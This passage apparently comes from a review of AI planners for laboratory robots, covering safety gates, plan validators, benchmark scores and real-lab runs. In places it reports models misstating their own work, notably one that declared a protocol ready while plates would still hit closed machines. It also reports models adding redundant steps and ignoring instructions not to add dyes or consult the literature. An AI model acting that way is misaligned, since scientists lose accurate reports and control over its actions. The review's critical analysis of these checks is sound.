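| LabEvolver without memory | 3 of 3 | 4.7 | 18 | 25.0 minutes |
| LabEvolver with memory | 3 of 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 13.4 minutes |

The published summary reports that LabEvolver reduced blocked commands by 60%, which refers to the drop from five with ReAct to two with LabEvolver, over three runs each. If both systems had the same underlying rate and blocked commands were independent, a difference at least this large in LabEvolver's favour would occur by chance 23% of the time. The larger drop, from 18 to 2, is mostly due to a single run with Qwen, which produced 15 of the 18 blocked commands.

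Few blocked commands don't necessarily mean safe work either, because the gate has less to block when an agent attempts less. The system that chose its actions directly had only two blocked commands, the same as LabEvolver, but it never reached the target. The savings in time and liquid are better supported, because LabEvolver was faster than ReAct with all three models. They also fit the results of a harder task with targets for both pH and electrical conductivity, where relevant memories from earlier runs cut the number of additions from 21 to 11 and the time by 55%.

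Other tests show that the system learns practical skills. After 40 practice pours of 20 grams of water, its average error was 0.083 grams, compared with 0.133 grams for the best of the other controllers. With settings adapted to water, sugar solution and olive oil, 41 of 43 pours came within 0.2 grams of the target. In ALFWorld, a simulated environment for household tasks, it completed 91.4% of 500 tasks within 20 steps, compared with 76.2% for ReAct.

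None of these tests measured whether the planner ranked dangers correctly. The gate would stop an arm from reaching for an object while it is holding another, but its three checks don't compare the risk of an acid splash with the risk of harmful vapour. Because the safety lessons come from commands that the gate blocked, a danger outside the gate's rules may produce no lesson. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human-written safety rules may limit how well the system copes with new kinds of failure.

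Learning about rare accidents from experience is also slow. After forty pours without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. An agent that learned only from those pours might reasonably conclude that the work was harmless. A laboratory could not let it practise with flammable solvents until enough fires had occurred for it to learn the risk.

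The way LabEvolver limits its memory could make this worse. It gradually lowers the score of any lesson that doesn't contribute to later successful runs, and deletes the lesson when its score falls below zero. On the 500 household tasks, this helped to keep the memory at 281 lessons, compared with 1,177 for a system that stored a procedure from every run. Forgetting unused lessons is sensible for pouring technique, but a warning about a rare but severe danger may go unused for hundreds of runs. Wang and colleagues don't report whether LabEvolver has ever deleted such a warning. A laboratory could prevent this by exempting safety lessons from deletion and having a chemist add warnings about accidents that the robot has never experienced.

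## Does checking a plan before it runs catch the errors?

LabEvolver's safety gate checks one command at a time, just before the arm moves. A laboratory can also check the whole plan before the first command runs, when fixing a mistake only requires rewriting some text. Every such check compares the plan with something else, such as the capacity of a well or the judgement of another model, and can find only the errors that the comparison reveals.

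### What each kind of check can see

For the blue-dye dilution, the main kinds of check would work like this:

| Check | Compares the plan with | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and units | The required form of a command | A transfer with no volume | A transfer of 10 microlitres instead of 100 |
| Equipment limits | The capacity and range of each device | 500 microlitres sent to a well that holds 360 | Water in place of dye |
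| Machine simulation | A software copy of the robot and its deck | A plate pushed into a closed plate reader | A missing mixing step |
| Agreement between steps | The rest of the plan | 600 microlitres of water prepared and 700 used | The same wrong dilution ratio in every step |
| Second model | Another model's reading of the request | A measurement at 450 nanometres instead of 630 | A misreading that both models share |
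| Expert review | A chemist's knowledge of the purpose | Dye too concentrated for the reader | One wrong volume among hundreds of lines |

A liquid-handling simulator would pass the dilution without its final discard step. It can also pass an experiment that would produce no useful data, because it tracks only tips, positions and volumes. If the planner mixes up two troughs and has the robot draw water instead of dye, the simulator reports no errors, because no well overflows and no tip is missing. If the plan ran on the real robot, the plate reader would return seven readings close to zero.

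*PRISM* checks plans in a digital twin, where simulated robot arms collide with objects as real ones would. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite planned a qPCR experiment, a reaction that copies a stretch of DNA and glows more brightly as the copies build up. The plan passed every simulation check, but it never removed the plate's sealing film before the measurement. The simulator missed this because a robot arm can carry a sealed plate as easily as an open one. A researcher noticed the omission and told the model, which added the step. The simulator doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, so a researcher reviews each plan after it passes.

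Software can fill part of this gap with rules for particular experiments. *AEGIS* (2026) gives examples such as mixing after each step of a serial dilution and changing the pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. The first rule would catch the missing mixing step in the table. But somebody has to write such rules for each type of experiment, and they help least with a new type.

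### Why the same check works better for a better planner

Suppose a validator passes 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If only 3.3% of a planner's plans are good, 1,000 plans include 33 good ones and 967 bad ones. The validator passes about 31 of the good plans and 48 of the bad ones, so only 39% of the plans that reach the robot are good. If 28.1% of the planner's plans are good, the same validator passes about 267 good plans and 36 bad ones, so 88% of the plans that reach the robot are good.

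If a share *g* of the plans is good, and a validator passes 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, the share of good plans among those passed is 0.95*g* / (0.95*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*)). The validator multiplies the ratio of good plans to bad ones by 19. For 95% of the passed plans to be good, half of all the plans must be good before checking. A laboratory therefore can't judge a validator without knowing how good the planner is.

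The calculation also assumes that the validator is equally likely to catch every bad plan. But a language model that checks another model's plan may make some of the same mistakes. Suppose one bad plan in five contains a misreading that the validator shares, such as taking "1:10" to mean one part in eleven, and the validator passes those plans as readily as good ones. It would then pass 23% of all bad plans, and the 88% would fall to 62% and the 39% to 12%.

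Adding a second validator doesn't help much if it misses the same errors as the first. It would raise the 88% to 99% if the two validators' errors were independent, but it raises the 62% only to 66% if both share the planner's misreading.

Repeated attempts also weaken the check. Many systems send a rejected plan back for revision and then check it again. If the planner never fixes the fault and the validator's mistakes are independent between rounds, a faulty plan with a 5% chance of passing each check has a 14% chance of passing within three rounds and a 46% chance within twelve. Revision has to repair plans often enough to make up for this.

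### Repairing the protocol first

Li and colleagues released LabCompiler in October 2026, which checks a protocol before translating any of it into machine commands. A language model marks suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. A verification step then compares the revision with the original to confirm that the defect is gone and the sound parts are intact. If the revision fails, the model receives the objections and tries again. If none passes within 12 rounds, the system marks the protocol as unresolved and excludes it from automated work.

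A protocol that passes is converted into two graphs, neither of which names a device. The first lists the operations, materials and amounts, along with the sentence each operation came from and the earlier operations it depends on. If the protocol gives no number, the graph omits it rather than inserting a default. Fixed rules then convert this graph into the second, which is built from the 26 standard actions. A reviewer can use the graphs to tell whether an error came from misunderstanding the protocol or from programming the machine.

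The graphs also provide one of the few direct tests of rewording in laboratory work. Experts rewrote 50 protocols ten ways each without changing their meaning, for example by reordering the content or converting units. The rewritten versions scored 96 to 98 out of 100 on three measures of agreement with the graph of the original. Without the first graph, they scored 83 to 90. This is encouraging, although a written protocol contains far more detail than the short request a scientist might type.

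Li and colleagues tested the repairs on their 2,000 protocols with planted defects. Each of the four classes of defect had 500 protocols: a wrong value or reagent, a deleted step, a contradiction between steps, and a vague instruction. Each system had to name the class and correct the protocol. A full repair earned two points and a partial repair earned one. The table shows the average on a scale from 0 to 100.

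| System | Class named correctly | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8% | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2% | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a coding agent | 64.2% | 46.8 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9% | 46.9 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 54.0 |

LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its procedure raised that model's repair score by 11 points, to about the same level as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The version with memory had also practised on 400 other planted defects and recorded lessons from the correct answers. The frontier models had no such practice, which partly explains that version's lead over them.

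Even the best average repair score, 54, is low, since it means that at most 54% of the protocols were fully repaired. Noticing that a step is missing is evidently much easier than writing the right one. LabCompiler with memory recognised 93.8% of the deleted steps as deletions, but its repair score for them was only 44.4.

Repeated checking had the same limit. In a separate comparison on 400 protocols, the full loop scored 10.4 points higher than a single pass on contradictions and 9.1 points higher on wrong values or reagents, but only 3.3 points higher on vague instructions and 1.7 on deleted steps. Rereading can expose a contradiction because both halves are in the text, but it can't supply a missing volume. The scoring may also penalise the right response to a vague instruction. Li and colleagues intend LabCompiler to leave a phrase like "an appropriate amount" for a person to settle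 when the evidence can't, but the defect would then presumably count as unresolved and score zero.

Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the group also used 259 protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition. These contained errors that the students had made and experts had corrected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 39.5 on repair, LabCompiler scored 45.8, and LabCompiler with memory scored 55.5. The lessons from planted defects therefore carried over to real mistakes. However, the experts kept only protocols with one clear main defect, so the test leaves out those with several interrelated problems.

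Every protocol in both sets contained an error, so the results can't show how often LabCompiler would make unneeded corrections to a sound protocol. A laboratory with mostly sound protocols would need to know that rate before using it.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the repairs, and experts independently scored 30% of the responses. The experts' average scores were within 1.8 points of the models' averages. This agreement supports the large differences in the table, but LabCompiler's lead without memory was smaller than 1.8 points. It was 1.5 points over Claude Opus 5 and almost nothing over Codex.

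The format of the test also matters. On 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% correctly and LabCompiler 86%, compared with 79% for humans. Both scored much lower on repairing protocols. The repair tests used different protocols, but the gap suggests that a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can repair a protocol without a list of answers.

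Li and colleagues then tested the translation into device code on 100 protocols, which experts had divided into 376 parts for machines and 267 for people. LabCompiler's code passed the device checks for 63.3% of the machine parts, compared with 50.4% for Claude Opus 5, the best of the models used directly. The average protocol had nearly four machine parts, so if failures were independent, fewer than one protocol in five would have passed the checks on every machine part.

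The two grading models also scored how faithfully the code carried out the intended experiment, giving zero to parts with no executable code. LabCompiler averaged 53.8 out of 100. If only the 63.3% of parts that passed earned points, those parts averaged about 85, so some code that met the devices' requirements still departed from the protocol.

### When one model checks another

The system in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (June 2026) uses a separate model for the check. One model, the parser, turns a written protocol into structured steps. Fixed rules then expand these steps into machine commands. Washing a plate four times, for example, becomes 34 commands. A second model compares the commands with the original text, looking for missing steps, wrong values and steps out of order. If it rejects the commands, it sends the problems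 it found to the parser, which has three attempts in all.

The developers tried seven parsers with three validators on 30 protocols for ELISA, a test that uses antibodies to measure a protein. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the validator, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.93 to about 0.95, and GPT-5 started at 0.998, leaving almost nothing to correct. When GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick was the validator, no parser improved meaningfully.

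The developers attribute this to those two validators passing plans too freely, but that can be only part of the reason. GPT-5 rejected between 40% and 95% of the first attempts by three of the weaker parsers, and almost none of the rejected plans passed later. Its objections evidently did little to help the parsers fix their mistakes.

They also conclude that correction works when the feedback comes from a different model but not when a model reviews its own output. But the quality of the validator explains these results without any special weakness in self-review. GPT-5 couldn't improve its own work because that work was already nearly perfect, and Llama 4 Maverick didn't improve any parser's work, including its own.

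Even the best validator passed many poor plans from the weakest parser. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, GPT-4.1-nano's average accuracy after correction was only about 0.13, yet about 40% of its plans eventually passed. If the average gives each protocol equal weight, the plans that passed were at most about a third correct on average. The accuracy measure penalizes extra steps, so it may understate the plans' quality. Even so, the result roughly matches the filtering arithmetic for a weak planner with several attempts.

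The fixed rules had a clearer benefit. With GPT-5 as the parser, they produced commands faster and more accurately than GPT-5 did when it wrote the commands directly. The commands GPT-5 wrote directly had mistakes in tips, coordinates and the order of steps.

### Several agents, or one agent and a simulator

*PRISM* (January 2026) divides planning among four agents. One searches the web for the procedure, another writes the plan, a third criticises it and a fourth corrects it. The paper compares this team with a single agent that does all the work. The comparison used five models from 2025 and allowed up to three rounds of revision. Some prompts specified the volumes and the plate layout, while open-ended ones left the model to work them out. The table shows the average score across the five models for the qPCR plans, on a scale from 0 to 1.

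| Prompt | Four agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes and layout given | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Open-ended | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The four-agent team scored higher than a single agent in three of the ten comparisons, the same in two and lower in five, so these scores don't support the developers' conclusion that the team is more accurate. With only six or eight items on the checklist, one or two items account for most of the differences. The developers also report that the team did better on a longer procedure for staining cells, where single agents left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order. A biologist reviewed those plans, but the developers give no scores for them.

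The fixed prompts had a larger effect than the number of agents, though they also gave the models more information and came with a different checklist. GPT-5's perfect score as a team of agents with fixed prompts means little, because the developers used that plan as the reference answer after a biologist validated it.

In 15 of the 20 combinations of model, prompt and number of agents, the plan was still not fully correct after three rounds of revision. In some, the plan got worse because the model added redundant steps, raised volumes to impractical levels or changed actions that were already correct.

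Feedback from the simulator was more useful. When six models turned a plan into robot commands, five left out the commands to open the plate reader and the thermocycler (the machine that heats and cools the samples) before inserting a plate. The simulator stopped at the collision and reported it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake after one message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported instance and needed another round for the rest. All six models had a physically possible plan by the third simulation, including the one that left the film on the plate.

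The developers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review its own commands without the simulator, for a plan that sent two plates to the same reader. It found the clash and moved one plate, then found that the plate was in the way in its new position and moved it again. It then described the protocol as ready, although the robot would still have pushed plates into closed machines. This is a single case, but a plausible explanation is that the clash could be found from the text of the plan, which listed both plates and their destinations but did not mention the closed lid.

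### Self-checks and human reviewers

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of self-check on five test tasks. It tested 20 versions of its system, built on GPT-4o and o3-mini, ten times on each task. In the guided check, the model answered narrow questions about known types of mistake, such as wrong units or too short a delay. In the unguided check, the model reviewed the whole procedure up to five times.

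Guided checks improved the accuracy of the steps more than unguided checks did. Unguided checks worked better for amounts of chemicals, cutting the error in those amounts by 37% in one group of systems and by more than half in the others. But the unguided checks always used o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, even when GPT-4o had written the plan, so the benefit may have come from the better model. Using o3-mini to write the plan reduced the same error by 75% to 83%.

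One task shows why the choice of model matters. The request called for ethylene carbonate as a 1% solution, but GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure chemical. A plan that therefore adds 5 microlitres of the solution delivers only 0.05 microlitres of ethylene carbonate. A reviewer that misread the request in the same way would find the calculation correct.

Some plans included extra steps for adding water. Panapitiya and colleagues found that most of these steps just split one addition into several, which made the procedure longer but didn't change the mixture.

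Three data scientists and software engineers also served as checkers, answering the system's questions about each task without correcting its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult tasks, the plans were less accurate with their answers than with a standard reply telling the system to use its best judgement. Unclear answers from a non-expert can evidently lead to a less accurate plan than no answers.

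An engineer who specialised in the robot improved the plans on most tasks but overlooked several faults, including missing stirring commands in one task and caps and stirring speeds assigned to the wrong plates in another. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss while an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. The study had only one expert, so it can't show how common such oversights are. A simple rule could check every plan for a stirring command, and the expert's attention would be more useful on problems like the 1% solution.

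### Runs on real equipment

The published scores for LabCompiler and AutoLabs come from comparisons with reference answers and from software checks, not from laboratory experiments. The other two systems ran some of their plans in the laboratory.

*PRISM* reports a qPCR plan that ran on robots from start to finish with no human help. The wells with DNA glowed strongly and the control wells stayed at baseline, in line with a scientist's results from doing the same experiment by hand. This is good evidence that the plan was sound, but it doesn't show how much the checks contributed. *PRISM* includes no runs of unchecked plans for comparison, and GPT-5 wrote correct robot commands for this experiment without feedback from the simulator.

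The developers of the dual-agent system ran two plans. Both had passed the validator at the first attempt, so neither run tested the correction loop. One plan was a simple dispensing task, and the other tested five batches of serum with a Bradford assay, which measures protein by the colour of a dye. The robot followed the assay protocol, and the readings rose steadily with protein concentration across the standards, from 5 to 25 micrograms per millilitre.

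The serum results were less satisfactory. The developers had diluted the samples to bring them within the range of the standards, but the measured concentrations, 2.2 to 4.5 micrograms per millilitre, were all below the weakest standard. The figures therefore depend on extending the calibration line below the range in which it was measured. The validator had no basis for flagging the plan, because the commands matched the written protocol and the samples' concentrations were still unknown. A chemist who saw the readings would probably repeat the assay with less diluted serum.

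## Why do some laboratories report success with such planners?

Planners that fail many tests have also produced real results. Coscientist and ChemCrow made known compounds in 2023, and later systems have found cheaper recipes for making protein and assembled DNA correctly. In most of these cases, a wrong suggestion did little harm and a reliable measurement soon revealed it. Experts had also prepared much of the work in advance. Newer models and selective reporting probably contribute too, but it is harder to tell how much.

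### Many attempts and a clear measurement

The largest reported success is in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. Researchers from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports a 40% lower cost per gram of protein than the state of the art, and 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 designed six rounds of reaction mixtures over six months, with more than 36,000 different reactions in total, according to Scientific American. ManufacturingTomorrow reports that GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis software, the results of earlier rounds and a preprint describing the state of the art.

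If both percentages describe the same mixture, the higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by 21%. For the total reduction to reach 40%, the ingredients must also have become about 24% cheaper per litre.

Errors do little damage in a search like this. A bad mixture uses up one small reaction, and the low reading leads GPT-5 to try something else. Even if only 1% of its mixtures beat the state of the art, a round of 6,000 would contain about 60 improvements. In a long synthesis, by contrast, one wrong step can ruin all the later steps.

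The comparison with a published benchmark doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed, because a chemist or a statistical program given the same 36,000 reactions might have done as well. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, attributes the gain to experiments that ran around the clock and shared data across many hypotheses, rather than to greater intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. Ginkgo and OpenAI both sell what the experiment demonstrated, but on this point they claim little for the model.

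After a large search, a laboratory also has to measure the winner again. If 1,000 mixtures were equally good and the readings had a random error of 5%, the highest reading would be about 16% too high on average.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* reports successes in work where more steps depend on earlier ones. Its system, ProtoPilot, wrote the protocols and the robot's code for several standard jobs in molecular biology. Users described what they wanted, answered its questions about DNA sequences, reagents and equipment, and confirmed the plan. The workflows produced two plasmids (small rings of DNA), 15 of 16 planned variants of them, and four longer pieces of DNA assembled from short fragments. Sequencing confirmed them all.

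Repeated attempts helped here too. The researchers sequenced 12 bacterial colonies for each of the four assembled pieces and needed only one correct colony per piece. They found the correct DNA in 29 of the 48 colonies, and this 60% success rate was ample. Earlier, 93 of 96 colonies had passed a cheaper test that checks the length of the DNA. If the researchers had relied on that test alone, they would have accepted many colonies with the wrong sequence.

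ProtoPilot also recovered from two failures during this assembly. In one, bacteria grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot's diagnosis was that the antibiotic had lost its strength and the plates held too much liquid, and it changed both. The second attempt worked, but because it made both changes together, the result doesn't show which problem had caused the growth.

One of ProtoPilot's simplest experiments was a serial dilution, in which the robot diluted a bacterial culture tenfold 12 times, in eight series. The readings fell in the right order, from about 0.71 for the culture to 0.13 after the first dilution, and then towards the blank's 0.039. These readings can confirm only the first few steps. The first dilution is about 0.09 above the blank, so the second should be about 0.009 above it and the third about 0.001. After that, a missed transfer would hardly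 change the reading.

The results show that ProtoPilot's workflows can work, with people confirming the plans. Nobody built the same DNA with another planner or from a scientist's protocol, so it is unknown whether ProtoPilot made the work faster or more reliable.

### What the model adds to a statistical optimiser

To measure a language model's contribution, researchers have to give it and a rival method the same number of experiments. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a reaction that uses light to make hydrogen from water. The task was to find the amounts of ten ingredients, including three dyes, two bases and salt, that would produce hydrogen fastest. The group simulated the reaction with a statistical model fitted to 1,027 real experiments. They could therefore repeat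 each search 20 times, with 150 simulated experiments per search, and compare the results with a known maximum of 28.37 micromoles an hour.

The rival method was Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how well each untested recipe would perform and how uncertain that estimate is, then chooses recipes that are likely to be good or informative. The group's own system, BORA, combines Bayesian optimisation with a language model. The language model proposes the first 50 recipes. Bayesian optimisation then does the routine searching, and BORA uses the language model again when progress stalls.

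| Who chose the recipes | Average best rate (micromoles an hour) | Searches that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical optimiser alone | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| BORA with o3 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 26.2 | 9 of 20 |
| BORA with GPT-5 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 21.3 | 1 of 20 |

The language models' advantage here came from more than a better start. When o3 began from the same 50 recipes as the statistical optimiser, it still averaged 24.6, compared with the optimiser's 12.0. One likely reason is that the optimiser treats each dye as a separate variable, so it can't use evidence that one dye slows the reaction to predict the effects of the other two. A language model can infer that dyes in general are harmful and stop using all three.

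The statistical part raised GPT-5's average by 3.8, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. It had no clear effect with o3, and when the searches ran one experiment at a time instead of ten, o3 did better without it (27.0 against 24.9).

These results come from a simulation with no measurement noise, and Cissé and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of Bayesian optimisation might do better. The models could also search the internet, where they sometimes found the group's own 2020 paper on this reaction.

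When the group attached that paper to GPT-5's instructions in BORA, the average best rate after 25 experiments rose from 7.5 to 18.5. But the final average fell from 25.1 to 21.8, and none of the 20 searches found the maximum. The group suspects the cause was the paper's remark that salt had only a small benefit, which had led them to drop it. Their later experiments showed that the best recipe contains salt. GPT-5 relied too much on a source that was broadly right, and did not correct the mistake within 150 experiments.

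### Narrow choices and expert preparation

GPT-5 in the protein experiment and the models in BORA mostly had to choose amounts. They could choose badly, but they did not have to work out how to move a plate or which procedure to follow, so many of the failures found in long protocols could not occur. This explanation also fits the high scores in atomic layer deposition, where models chose from a few reactor commands. It doesn't explain the results of ProtoPilot, which wrote whole protocols and owed its advantage largely to expert knowledge built into the system.

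BioLab bench, the test set published with ProtoPilot, shows how much this knowledge matters. Its 294 tasks are based on 98 expert protocols. In one part, the system has to turn a protocol into robot code. To pass, the code must be valid Python, its amounts must match the written procedure, and the robot's software must accept it.

ProtoPilot's code passed all three checks in 96.6% of tasks. The best general model, Grok-4.3, passed in 35.0%, while GPT-5.5 passed in 17.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 7.5%. Yet GPT-5.5 scored higher than ProtoPilot for following the protocol, at 98.3% against 94.1%. The general models mostly got the experiment right, but their code didn't meet the robot's requirements. ProtoPilot had a library of routines built from experts' rules and information about the robot's software, and it revised those routines when they failed code checks. It also passed in 85% to 91% of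 tasks on robots from three other manufacturers, with 34 tasks for each.

These pass rates measure whether a plan can be executed, not whether it is scientifically right. To judge quality, three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems without knowing which system had written each one. They ranked ProtoPilot first in 82%, 38% and 91% of cases. The second scientist evidently valued different things from the other two, but still ranked ProtoPilot first more often than any other system. The developers attribute the spread to how strict each scientist was, but strictness can't explain it, because even the strictest judge has to rank one protocol first.

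Expert preparation also helps explain why agents can run instruments well and still reach wrong conclusions. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned 37 real physics experiments into virtual instruments that mostly replay recorded data. The tasks include finding the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting and counting the atomic steps on a surface. Ten configurations of models and agent software attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. The agents planned the measurements, wrote the code and analysed the data without human help.

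The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. GPT-4o also did much worse on atomic force microscope tasks that needed image analysis. For the measurements, the table-top agents had a recommended workflow, working code templates and automatic reminders to wait for a scan to finish. Their instructions contained no comparable guidance on which physical formula to use.

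Lack of physics knowledge explained only part of the agents' trouble with analysis. When Cai and colleagues gave the agents clean data and no instruments, Claude Opus 4.6's analysis score rose from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-codex's from 44% to 81%. The long measurement session may have distracted the agents, or they may have collected poor data. The experiment removed the session and replaced the data at the same time, so its results can't separate these explanations. Either way, an agent that analyzes a finished dataset well may do much worse when it has to run the whole experiment.

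In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory without experts or robots to carry out the tasks for them. Some had language models from mid-2025 and others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. If the groups were about equal in size, these figures represent four people and five. With so few completions, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, but a large one, such as a rise to 20%, is unlikely.

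The trial tested models as advisers to people, not as autonomous planners. A novice can carry out a correct instruction badly, while a robot with tested routines is more likely to repeat a transfer accurately. The low completion rates therefore don't contradict ProtoPilot's results or show how good the models' plans were. They do suggest that a laboratory shouldn't expect a model's advice to replace the experience of the staff behind the published successes.

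### Newer models

Many of the low scores in earlier tests belong to models from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might explain some of the successes. A fair comparison between generations keeps the task, the surrounding software and the scoring the same, and the following comparisons do so or come close.

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best hydrogen recipe with past data attached | GPT-5: 11 of 20 searches | GPT-5.2: 20 of 20 |
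| Obey an instruction never to add dyes | o3: 2 of 10 searches | GPT-5: 10 of 10 |
| Choose hydrogen recipes without the statistical optimiser | o3: average 26.2 | GPT-5: average 21.3 |
| Table-top experiments, scored out of 4 | Claude Opus 4.5: 1.94 | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.22 |
| Table-top experiments, scored out of 4 | GPT-5.2-codex: 1.97 | GPT-5.3-codex: 2.19 |

The first two improvements are too large to attribute to chance, but neither shows greater skill at chemistry. In the first task, the attached data already contained the best recipe, so the model only had to find and repeat it. The second task tests whether a model follows an instruction, and GPT-5 did not do even that consistently. When the group told it not to consult the literature, it followed this instruction throughout in only 10 of 20 searches.

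In the third comparison, GPT-5 did worse than the older o3 at choosing recipes by itself, by about four times the standard error of the difference. The improvements on the table-top experiments are small, and Cai and colleagues' tests could reliably separate only the strongest configurations from the weakest. The clearest improvement in chemistry is on reaction mechanisms, where GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5. Newer models are better at many of the relevant skills, but not necessarily at a particular laboratory's task.

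Other comparisons vary more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex ran in different companies' agent software, so their scores don't show which model is better. ProtoPilot did better than GPT-5.5, but it is a purpose-built system and GPT-5.5 is a general model. GPT-4's syntheses in 2023 and GPT-5's protein recipes in 2026 were different tasks in different laboratories, so comparing them can't measure progress between the two models.

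### Which results reach print

Selective reporting could make planners look more reliable than they are, even if every published result is true. BORA with o3 found the best hydrogen recipe in 4 of 20 searches. If ten laboratories each ran it once, about two would find the best recipe. If only those two published, readers would see two successes and no failures.

A single published run is also unlikely to reveal rare but serious failures. For example, one BORA search in 20 did badly because GPT-5 wrongly decided that adding a base was harmful. Cissé and colleagues therefore recommend many simulated runs before a planner controls a real experiment.

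Developers usually choose which experiments to attempt, and they have reasons to publish the ones that work. Nothing suggests that the teams behind the protein and DNA experiments hid failed campaigns, and ProtoPilot's developers report the variant that failed and the two problems they had to fix. Some claims of success also have little public evidence. Scientific American reports that Lila Sciences, a start-up, claims to have developed an experimental cancer treatment at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort. The magazine describes this as a company case study, not an independently established benchmark.

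The choice of task can matter more than the choice of model. Cai and colleagues used 37 tasks written by experts and 47 that software generated from published papers and datasets and an expert then reviewed. Nine configurations averaged 1.88 out of 4 on the expert-written tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones. That difference is about four times the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were probably higher on the generated tasks because they needed narrower analysis and fewer expert judgements.
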